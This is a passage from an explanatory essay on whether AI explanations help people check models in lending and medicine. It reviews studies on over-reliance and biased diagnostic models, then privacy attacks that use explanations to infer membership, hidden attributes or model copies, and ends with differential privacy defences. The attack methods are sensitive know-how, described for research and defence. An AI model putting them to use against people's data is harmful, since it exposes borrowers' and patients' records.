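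*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several later studies in which explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites attempts to make people more careful, for instance by having them think before accepting an answer. These attempts reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. In the loan example, they would move the officer from the right-hand column back towards the left.

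### Whether a more faithful explanation helps

One possible reason for these results is that the explanations were unfaithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task where they knew the true explanation and could make it less correct by a chosen amount.

Their 200 participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had made each line by adding a peak (for A) or a valley (for B) at a random place in random noise. The noise also contained peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heat map to see which part of the line determined the class. There was no real AI, since the added peak or valley set the label. The highlighted region overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 lines with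 feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

| Overlap with the true region | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The results suggest a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which the heat map was nearly worthless even though it still covered most of the right region. Nobody in the two lowest groups predicted more than 75% of the lines correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The threshold can't be placed more exactly because the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The experiment also had no group without a heat map, so it is unclear whether a poor one misled people or just didn't help them. Even so, improving an explanation method may not help users, particularly if the method was poor to begin with.

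Perfect explanations weren't enough either. In the 100% group, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the lines correctly, and most of the others stayed much closer to guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend, and two said they had found no pattern. Some may have struggled to put a shape into words. But if the mistake was real, it is worrying for validation, because a checker could predict a model's decisions well while believing that it relied on something harmless. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 70% group, 40% said they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the 55% group.

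Baer and colleagues' simulated AI never made errors, so their experiment could test whether people predict a model's behavior but not whether they catch its mistakes. Seeing what happens when a faithful explanation exposes a bad model requires a different kind of experiment.

### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations helped 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants find a model's errors. The trial ran from April 2022 to January 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers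 used a model they had deliberately biased.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the image regions the model had used. For the age-biased model, the maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

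Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (the figures in the table are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Because the interval includes both a recovery of nearly two thirds of the loss and the possibility that heat maps made it worse, the result doesn't establish that explanations don't help. It does make it very unlikely that clinicians saw the highlighted bones and disregarded the model, which a regulator who relies on explanations as a safeguard would need them to do.

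*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with specialists. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI's predictions (87.7%), then with saliency maps as well (88.5%). The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The most rigorous of these found that counterfactuals did better than other explanations on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but its participants were not experts, and the loan officer in the right-hand column would also report satisfaction.

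### The cost of checking an answer

Fok and Weld propose that explanations so often fail because they don't make an answer easier to verify. In their view, an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them check the answer with less effort than working it out themselves, whether or not it shows how the model reached that answer.

A little arithmetic shows why the cost matters. Say it takes a time s to solve a case from scratch and a time v to check the model's answer, and the model is right with probability p. Someone who checks first, and solves the case only if the answer fails, spends on average

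v + (1 − p)s

Checking the model's answer, and solving the problem only if the answer is wrong, saves time on average when checking takes less time than solving multiplied by the probability that the model is right. If solving takes ten minutes, checking takes one and the model is right 60% of the time, the average is five minutes. If checking also takes ten minutes, the average is fourteen, and ignoring the model would be quicker.

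A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can reliably check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own and has help from a model that is right only 10% of the time. If the model's explanations always let her tell whether it is right, she can accept its correct answers and classify the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

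A maze fits this theory well. When an AI answers that a maze has a way through, it can draw the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the one drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. However, a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through, and if the AI answers that there is none, it has no path to draw. A valid path to one of three exits also doesn't show which exit is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to all three.

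A cited source can be nearly as good. If a model answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm it in seconds. This only works if the reader trusts the source and looks at it, and people don't always look. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) mention an earlier study in which participants opened links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Over-reliance still fell, perhaps because the sources were reputable. If so, an impressive but irrelevant citation might reassure people just as well.

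Warren and colleagues let participants open the documents with a click but hid where the documents came from. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, and chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants who also had a written explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. The researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim because people in untimed pilot sessions had often read the documents and ignored the AI altogether, which suggests that a good source can make the explanation unnecessary.

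A heat map on a scan is the least useful of these explanations for finding errors, because it shows where the model looked but not whether its answer is right. If the map highlights a lung, the model may still have misread it. If it highlights a collarbone, the clinician has a reason to distrust the model, but the patient may still have pneumonia, and the clinician now has to make the diagnosis from scratch. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians mostly didn't even recognize that the model's reasoning was flawed.

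Loan decisions are more like the scan than the maze. The loan officer can easily check a stated fact, such as a missed payment, against the file, but can't use the file to verify an 18% chance of default.

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 earlier tests. They wanted to know when a team of a person and a model outperforms either one alone, which is a demanding standard. In 24 of the tests, including one on lending, the explanation didn't allow people to verify the answer. The team fell short in 21 of these. It met the standard in the other three, but so did teams in which people saw only predictions and confidence scores. The team met the standard in all five tests where the explanation did allow verification. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, so the match between verification and team performance is weaker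 evidence than if someone had classified the explanations before running the experiments.

Under the theory, faithfulness also hardly matters for a single decision, because someone can check a self-contained argument whether or not the model used it. But the lender also wants to know whether the network will treat the next applicant properly, and for that the explanation has to describe how the network makes its decisions.

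### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent arguments for an answer, which might make checking easier or might just make errors more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They asked high school graduates to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of about 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, exactly half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. Because of that even split, the third column below can be calculated from the other two.

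| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning text led to just as many correct judgements as the two-sided arguments did. This result doesn't quite support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right from wrong. False trust, the share of approved answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lower in all the other groups (40.9% to 43.9%), although the paper's introduction states that reasoning texts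 and one-sided arguments increased it. With fewer than about 200 judgements per group, a gap of six or seven points could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided arguments look the most promising for validation because they were the only kind that noticeably reduced how often participants accepted wrong answers. But a participant's approval still added very little assurance, since the answers approved in that group were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for answers picked at random.

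The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction agreed with it on 62.5% of the questions it got right and answered correctly on 27.5% of those it got wrong. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations written by experts helped much less, with accuracy reaching 55.5%. These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with the language model's explanations did better than they would have by accepting every AI answer.

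This is what a useful explanation should do, and blind trust can't explain it. It fits the verification theory if readers could check the model's arguments against the question. But Fok and Weld had classed written rationales for a logical reasoning task as not allowing verification, so either the theory is wrong about such tasks or the newer explanations were good enough to make verification possible. The theory needs a way to measure how much effort checking takes before it can predict which explanations will work.

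### Professionals and auditors

People who know the subject should be better at spotting a model's errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, with or without help from GPT-4, which was an old model by the time the results came out. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained almost nothing.

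Seeing GPT-4's reasoning apparently didn't help radiologists reject bad advice, although the paper attributes the benefit to their spotting errors in the reasoning. They followed 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its reasoning, and 25% to 31% when they saw the diagnosis alone. The group that saw the reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it didn't. This group still did better after a statistical adjustment for that difference, but its advantage was no longer significant in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. GPT-4 on its own outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more would have raised their scores.

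The results for the ranked list give a clearer reason for caution. When the list's top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Listing alternatives evidently differs from arguing against the answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

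*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, tutors who saw only the suggestion were also wrong 66% of the time, and crowdworkers 76%. Adding written reasoning raised these error rates to 75% and 80%, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. When parts of the text were also highlighted, tutors again did better than crowdworkers (72% against 84%). Training helped somewhat, but written reasoning still increased over-reliance overall. These percentages include mistakes that people would have made without the AI, so they overstate its influence.

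Radiologists and tutors are experts in the task, which is different from being trained to audit a model. They also judge one output at a time, usually quickly. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions of this kind and expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing. A bright collarbone on one patient's heat map might be noise, but an auditor can look at heat maps for hundreds of patients, and a collarbone that was bright in every patient over 80 would be hard to miss. The auditor could then test the suspicion by experiment, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the markers on X-rays. Having time and a whole model to examine doesn't guarantee success, though, as the 2022 study of planted shortcuts showed.

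A lender can test whether explanations help its loan officers catch errors. It could add some past applications with known errors to the officers' queue, show explanations with half of them, and record how many errors the officers catch, how many sound recommendations they reject and how long they take. If they catch no more errors with explanations than without, their approval of a decision shouldn't count as stronger evidence that it was sound just because they saw an explanation.

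## What explanations disclose about sensitive data

An explanation is no use to a checker if the lender won't show it. Lenders have commercial reasons for secrecy, but they also have a better one, which is that explanations can contain information about people, including some who have nothing to do with the decision. Researchers usually measure this by playing an outsider who tries to recover what the lender meant to keep private. The outsider may be after any of these:

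- Membership: whether a given person's record was in the training data. If the lender trained its network on past borrowers, membership shows that someone once borrowed from it. If a clinic trained a model on patients with HIV, membership reveals a diagnosis.
- The contents of a record: one hidden fact, such as a person's ethnicity (attribute inference), or the whole record (model inversion).
- The model: a copy good enough to predict the lender's decisions (model extraction).

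When a lender explains a decision, the explanation may expose the applicant's record or that of a past borrower in the training data. Methods that protect past borrowers, such as differential privacy, do not protect an applicant whose record was never in the training data.

### Reading an income off a chart

Suppose the lender used a simple linear credit score instead of its network. For a linear model, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

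attribution = weight × (income − average income)

Suppose the weight on income is 0.02, the average income is 40 (in thousands of dollars), and the chart for a refused applicant shows −0.3 for income. Dividing −0.3 by 0.02 gives −15, so she earns 15 less than the average and her income is 25. The chart doesn't show her income, but anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate it exactly. The incomes and scores of two other applicants are enough to determine both the weight and the average.

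A more complicated model doesn't necessarily protect an applicant's privacy. In the compounding loan model, with a person who has no debts or late payments as the reference, an applicant with only debts scores 10 for debt and 0 for late payments. An applicant with only late payments scores 0 and 20, and one with both scores 20 and 30. Each pair of scores matches only one combination of debts and late payments, so someone who knows the model can work out an applicant's whole record from her scores.

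An attribution score reveals less about a person's data when many values would produce the same score. If the model treats all incomes above 60 alike, a high earner's score reveals only that her income is above 60. Attributions therefore tend to reveal most about the facts that affect the decision most, which are also the facts a checker most needs to see.

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) tested how far this applies to neural networks and other complex models, using explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They assumed that a company shares its charts without the applications behind them, for example with a contractor checking for bias, or that customers post their charts online. With 100 queries and a set of similar records, an outsider could estimate the hidden inputs with an average error of about 10% of each input's range. Without those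 records, the outsider could recover at least 30% of the inputs, with an average error of 14%.

On census data, the attack's average error was 7.7% of the range, compared with 19.3% for guessing, so using the charts reduced the error by about 60%. The same attack was barely better than guessing on LIME explanations, with an error of 18.8%, and somewhat better on DeepLIFT, at 15.3%. But Luo and colleagues designed the attack for Shapley values, so these results don't show that LIME and DeepLIFT are safe.

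They also estimate how much a score reveals about its input, in bits:

information = ½ log₂ (variance of the scores / variance of the sampling error)

The sampling error comes from the software's approximations. If the scores have 16 times the variance of the error, the formula gives 2 bits, about as much as learning which income quartile of applicants she is in. The information reaches zero only when the scores are pure noise and therefore explain nothing. The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions and leaves out uncertainty about the applicant's other facts, so it may overstate the leak. Even so, a lender that removes the applications and sends a regulator only the charts protects its customers much less than it probably thinks.

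### How an explanation reaches an outsider

An applicant who reads her own chart learns nothing private about herself, but the same chart could tell her landlord what she earns. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that many described the attacker only as "black-box", meaning unable to see inside the model. This label hides large differences in how the attacker got hold of the explanation. They identify five routes, which look like this in the loan case:

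- Target-released: the lender's website returns a chart to anyone who applies.
- Attacker-derived: the website gives only decisions, but a rival submits many slightly different applications and works out its own explanations from the results.
- Secondary disclosure: an applicant shares her refusal letter, or a thief takes a copy from the lender's files.
- Privileged access: a contractor who helps to debug the network can calculate how much each past borrower influenced it.
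- Released global artifact: the lender publishes a small decision tree that imitates the network.

If the lender stops showing charts on its website, it blocks only attacks that use explanations it releases itself. Zhao and colleagues built substitute explanations for an image classifier that offered none, and used them to reconstruct its input images more accurately than they could from its predictions alone. Limiting the number of queries doesn't help an applicant whose letter has already been stolen. The lender also can't take back a published decision tree that imitates its model, and Naretto and colleagues found that such imitations can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does.

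### How much the explanation adds

Outsiders can learn something from a model's predictions alone, so the success of an attack doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Oksuz and colleagues define the added leakage as a difference:

added leakage = M(prediction, explanation, K, Q) − M(prediction, K, Q)

The leakage added by explanations is the increase in an attacker's success when they are available, with the attacker's prior knowledge and number of queries held fixed. In a study of brain recordings by Ezzeddine and colleagues, the attacker correctly guessed whether a record was in the model's training data 58% of the time without counterfactual explanations and 77% of the time with them, an increase of 19 percentage points. Few studies isolate this effect, because researchers often improve the attack at the same time as they add the explanations.

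In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) tried to infer people's race and sex from four kinds of attribution, using data about census incomes, criminal defendants, law students and credit card customers. The model used race and sex as inputs in half of the experiments. They withheld both in the other half, though other inputs could still act as proxies, as occupation might for sex.

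They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (of the people the attack assigns to a group, the share who belong to it) with recall (the share of the group that the attack finds). The table gives averages over the four datasets and, for explanations, over the four methods as well. The figures for predictions alone come from earlier work by Aalmoes and colleagues, which used the same set-up.

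| Attribute | From explanations | From predictions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Race, used by the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sex, used by the model | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Race, withheld | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex, withheld | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that an attacker can infer a sensitive attribute better from explanations than from predictions, whether or not the model uses that attribute. Their averages support this only for models that use it. For models that don't, explanations helped a little in some cases, such as inferring sex from the census data (0.82 to 0.85 from explanations, against 0.80 from predictions).

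The attack's scores for withheld attributes are also less impressive than they look. Its F1 scores for sex on the credit card data were 0.72 to 0.74, but if 60% of a lender's customers are women, labeling every customer a woman gives a score of 0.75. These results therefore give a lender that leaves sex out of its model little reason to keep its explanations secret, particularly if it already reveals the predicted probabilities.

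### Whether someone was in the training data

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) was the first extensive analysis of what explanations reveal about training data. It starts with gradient explanations. Training tends to move a network's boundary between approval and refusal away from the people in the training data, which makes its predictions about them more confident. Far from that boundary, a small change in any input barely changes the output, so the gradients are small.

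A simple logistic model shows the effect. Its gradient for each input is

weight × p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability. For someone at 50%, each weight is multiplied by 0.25. For someone at 2%, the multiplier is about 0.02, so all her scores are roughly 13 times smaller. Uniformly small scores are therefore a hint that the model has seen someone before.

An attack based on this hint worked on shopping records with 600 inputs each and on Texas hospital stays with 6,170, but did no better than chance on census incomes or diabetic patients' records. Memorisation probably accounts for much of the difference. The shopping network classified all of its training records correctly but only 75% of new ones, whereas the census network scored 85% on both. But memorisation isn't enough by itself. The attack failed on an image classifier that scored 97% on its training pictures and 29% on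 new ones, because gradients vary so much from picture to picture.

In the logistic model, someone who already knows the predicted probability p learns nothing more about membership from the size of the gradients. Shokri and colleagues found much the same in their experiments, where combining several sources of information worked no better than using the best one alone. A gradient explanation is therefore most revealing when the lender discloses its decision but not the probability.

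The attack did no better than guessing when it used explanations from LIME or SmoothGrad, both of which test altered versions of the input. Shokri and colleagues suspect that this result reflects a weakness of those methods. The altered inputs are often unlike any real record, and if a network has memorised its training data, a good explanation ought to show it. Some explanations may therefore reveal little about the training data partly because they do not accurately reflect the model.

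Later work makes even this protection doubtful. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which Liu and colleagues used seven explanation methods, including LIME and SmoothGrad, to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The attack could usually tell training images from new ones. A version that altered the images without using explanations also beat older attacks, so part of the leak came from the confidence scores.

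### What average accuracy hides

Counterfactual explanations can reveal whether someone was in the training data for a related reason. If training moves the decision boundary away from past borrowers, they should need larger changes than other people to get a different decision. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) with an attacker who sees one counterfactual per person and has 5,000 similar records. The attacker trains other networks on those records to learn how far away a counterfactual usually is for someone who wasn't in the training data.

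They generated counterfactuals in three ways: following the gradient, searching at random, and searching with a generative model that produces only realistic people. In each cell below, the first figure is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). The second is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members (guessing would find 1%).

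| Data | Gradient | Random search | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.583, 1.35% | 0.503, 3.72% | 0.679, 5.13% |
| Census incomes | 0.499, 1.58% | 0.510, 0.95% | 0.507, 1.34% |
| Diabetic patients | 0.505, 1.13% | 0.505, 1.59% | (found no counterfactuals) |

The attack is near chance on two of the three datasets, so a lender can't infer the risk from the type of explanation alone. The highest figures came from the generative model, where members were unexpectedly closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were, probably because such models tend to produce people who resemble those in their training data. The researchers reversed the attack's rule to match this pattern, so the result depends on knowing whether members are closer or farther away.

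The random search on credit data shows why the average can mislead. Its AUC of 0.503 is barely better than guessing, yet at the 1% setting the attack found nearly four times as many members as guessing would. An attack can fail on almost everyone and still be dangerous to a few. If it identifies one person in a hundred with certainty and guesses about the rest, it will be right 50.5% of the time, which looks harmless even though that person is exposed. For this reason, Pawelczyk and colleagues emphasise how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging few non-members.

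The risk implied by the 5.13% depends on the share of borrowers among the people tested. Suppose an outsider tests 5,000 past borrowers mixed with 5,000 other people. The attack flags about 257 borrowers and 50 others, so 84% of the people it flags are borrowers. If the same 5,000 borrowers are in a list of 500,000 people, the attack flags the same 257 borrowers but also 4,950 others, so only about 5% of the people it flags are borrowers. The leak is therefore more serious for someone whose membership the outsider already suspects.

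### Explanations that show training records

An influential training example needs no statistical detective work, because the explanation is somebody's record. The influence of a past borrower on a decision is roughly

influence = error without her record − error with it

where the error is the model's error on the case being explained. A record often has a large influence on the model's output for that same person. If an outsider enters a past borrower's details and asks for the most influential examples, the answer may well include the borrower herself, which proves that she was in the training data. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that explanations of this kind are easy for ordinary users to understand but can breach privacy when they reveal real records.

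Shokri and colleagues measured how often a training record was among the five examples that most influenced the model's prediction for that record. They used simple logistic models with about 2,000 training records, drawn from census incomes, data on diabetic patients, and photographs of dogs and fish. The table compares some of the smaller groups with the whole dataset.

| Group | Share of the data | Records revealed | Whole dataset |
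|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs containing birds | 0.6% | 84% | 24% |
| Diabetic patients under 10 | 0.2% | 100% | 63% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people in the census data | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Black people in the census data | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| People under 20 in the census data | 5% | 1% | 21% |

Some of these groups are tiny (0.2% of 2,000 records is four children), so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. A model can't learn much about an unusual record from the others, so most of what it learns about that record has to come from the record itself.

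Being in a minority doesn't always increase the risk, however. Only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 in the census data earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict this group's incomes from age without relying on any one person's data. People are more exposed when their outcomes are hard to predict from other people's data. Decisions about them also most need checking, because average performance is a poor measure of how well the model works for them.

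An outsider who repeatedly requests explanations can recover many training records. One such attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training photographs, each as the 2,048 numbers the model used as input. The same attack recovered only 4% to 5% of the patient and census records, which had far fewer inputs.

### Copying the model

The equation that reveals an applicant's income from the model's weight also works in reverse. An applicant knows her own income, so she can learn something about the weight from her chart. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals them all. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which copying a small network that recognises handwritten digits to 95% accuracy took 1,000 plain answers but only 10 gradient explanations. Each explanation contains a number for every pixel, while a plain answer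 is a single digit.

Counterfactual explanations help someone copy a model by showing where its decisions change. Aïvodji and colleagues used them to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of census cases after 1,000 queries, and Khouna and colleagues recovered decision trees exactly.

Copying the model mainly threatens the lender's trade secrets, but it can also affect the people in the data. Outsiders with a good copy can use it to prepare attacks that try to uncover whose data the model was trained on or what individual records contain, without the lender noticing any unusual queries.

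Copying is also hard to separate from validation. In Günther and colleagues' theory, an explanation is informative if it rules out enough of the functions that the model might be, and someone copying the model wants to rule out all but one. If an outside checker can learn a great deal from explanations about how the lender treats other applicants, a rival can learn much of what it needs to imitate the lender. A regulator with a legal right to inspect the model raises no such problem, so the lender has a much stronger objection to showing informative explanations to some checkers than to others.

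### Language models

Nearly all these measurements come from models far simpler than a language model. The 25 studies cover tables, images, graphs and sensor readings, and Oksuz and colleagues list explanations of language models as a research gap. The measured leakage rates may not apply to a lender that uses a language model.

Some of the risks are easier to see when the explanation is in plain English. Suppose the lender puts ten past cases in the prompt as examples for the model to follow. The model might justify a refusal by writing that the applicant resembles a nurse who defaulted after her divorce, which would reveal the nurse's history to the applicant without any mathematics. Language models can leak data from such prompts, according to research that Allana and colleagues cite.

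The full reasoning text probably reveals sensitive data more often than the final answer does. In Young's tests, the reasoning texts mentioned the planted hint about three times as often as the final answers did. That was a reason to let an auditor read the whole text, but it would also be a reason not to show the applicant the text if the hint were a confidential fact about another customer.

Tools that trace a model's output to documents in its training data would raise the same problem as influential examples. They could help a checker find faults, such as a refusal that depended on an outdated policy manual. Naming a public web page discloses little, but if a bank had trained the model on customers' letters, naming a letter would show that the customer was in the training data, and quoting it would reveal what she wrote. None of the 25 studies attacked such a tool, so it is unknown how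 often one would expose someone, or whether people with unusual records would again be the most exposed.

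## Explaining and checking a model without exposing its data

A lender can let people check its decisions without exposing its past borrowers by changing what it releases or by restricting who can see it. The first approach suits explanations for applicants, who could share them with anyone. Regulators and auditors need more detail than any lender could safely publish, so restricted access suits them better.

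### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a released result. Take a training set D and another set D′ that differs from it by a single person's record. A randomised procedure M, which might train a network or produce a chart, is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

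The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stricter protection. The number δ is a tiny allowance for the protection to fail. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

A simple count shows how noise achieves this. Suppose the lender wants to publish how many of its borrowers in a town defaulted. The count is 41 with a certain woman's record and 40 without it. The lender adds random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every step of 1/ε away from zero. With a budget of ε = 1, a published figure of 43 is e times as likely if the true count is 41 as if it is 40. The typical error is only about 1.4 borrowers, so the figure is still useful.

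The same factor limits what an outsider can conclude about membership. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman is in the training data, his odds are 1 to 1. With a budget of 1 and δ at zero, what he sees can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, which would raise his estimate to 73%. If he starts at 10%, it can rise to about 23%. With a budget of 8, the odds can grow almost 3,000-fold, and a 50% estimate can rise to 99.97%.

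The limit covers only what her own record adds. If the data show that people in her line of work often default, an outsider can apply that pattern to her even if she never borrowed from this lender.

### Where to add the noise

The lender can protect borrowers' records by adding noise while it trains the network. In each training step, it works out how each borrower's record would change the network's numbers, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, adds noise to the total and updates the network. Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* that nobody can undo this protection by doing further calculations on a private result, a property called post-processing. An explanation calculated from a private network is therefore as private as the network, however many applicants ask for one.

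This is true only of explanations that don't use the records again. SHAP often fills in an absent input with values from real past borrowers, so the chart depends on their records directly as well as through the network. Records used this way need their own protection.

Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, add the noise while computing the explanation instead. Like LIME, their method finds a linear function that approximates the model near the applicant. It fits this function to real records, giving more weight to those that resemble her, and adds noise at each fitting step. The amount of noise depends on how far any one record could move a step. They prove that this is at most c/m, where m is the number of records and c is a constant, provided that the weights fall quickly enough with distance from the applicant. Weights of 1/distance fall too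 slowly, because a very unusual borrower could then shift the explanation by any amount.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method's extra error is at most about

√n / (m × ε)

where n is the number of inputs. Halving the budget therefore doubles this limit, as does halving the number of records.

Every new explanation draws on the same records and uses more of the privacy budget. If the amounts are simply added, a lender that explains forty thousand decisions a year on a total budget of 1 can use only 0.000025 for each. Tighter accounting helps, since for small budgets the total grows more like the square root of the number of explanations, but each share is still tiny. Patel and colleagues use less of the budget by starting from explanations they have already released for similar applicants, which are private and can be reused without drawing on it further. They also propose a final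 mode that relies only on past explanations and uses none of the budget.

Reusing explanations works when the model treats similar people similarly, which a checker can't assume. If the model treats one applicant differently from similar applicants, an explanation reused from one of them is likely to miss the difference.

Using both kinds of noise also has a drawback. In their experiments, stricter privacy for the model made the explanations worse, because noise in training makes the model's decision boundary more erratic, and fitting the explanations then takes longer. For a lender with many applicants, private training with explanations that don't use the records looks like the better choice.

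### Explanations that name influential records

Neither approach can make it safe to show someone an influential training example. Suppose an explanation displays the record of a nurse who once defaulted. If her record weren't in the data, the probability of displaying it would be zero, and multiplying that by e^ε gives zero for any privacy budget ε. So by the inequality, the probability of displaying her record when it is in the data can be at most δ, which means a private method could almost never display it.

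Publishing influence scores without names creates a similar conflict. Differential privacy keeps every record's influence small, so a strictly private model should have hardly any influential records to report.

Checkers lose less from this than they might expect. If no single record can matter much, a refusal can't depend on one outdated or mistaken file, which is one of the faults that such explanations are good at finding. Faults shared by many records can remain, because the limit for k records is e^(kε), which is effectively no limit when k is in the hundreds. Even if the lender that bought a smaller bank trained its network privately, the network could learn from that bank's customers that a missing second phone number is a bad sign, and an attribution could still reveal this.

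Private training may also make a model's predictions worse for people with unusual records. The model depends on those people's own records to predict their cases correctly, and private training limits how much it can learn from any one record.

### Testing private training

Huang and colleagues tested private training on image classifiers that other developers had already trained on public pictures. They trained these further on 10,000 pictures from each of several datasets, with different privacy budgets, and tried to work out from the explanations which pictures they had used. Their strongest attack adds up the sizes of all the scores in a picture's explanation and compares the total with those from other networks, some trained with that picture and some without it.

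The table shows results for an attribution method that multiplies each input by its gradient. "Members found" is the share of training pictures that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of the others, so guessing would find 1%. The second column gives the theoretical maximum, ignoring δ. The datasets are photographs of ten kinds of object, photographs of a hundred kinds, and pictures of house numbers. Only accuracy figures are available for the house numbers.

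| Budget | A 50% suspicion could rise to | Members found (ten kinds, hundred kinds) | Accuracy on new pictures (ten kinds, hundred kinds, house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None set | 100% | 15.3%, 13.3% | 96.1%, 80.1%, 91.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.0%, 1.5% | 96.6%, 84.3%, 88.9% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.6%, 1.3% | 96.5%, 80.9%, 86.9% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3%, 1.1% | 96.2%, 77.3%, 84.1% |

Private training clearly worked against this attack. At a privacy budget of 8, though, this protection has only been shown by experiment. The mathematical guarantee is too weak to rule out an attack that is almost always right, so someone may yet invent a better one.

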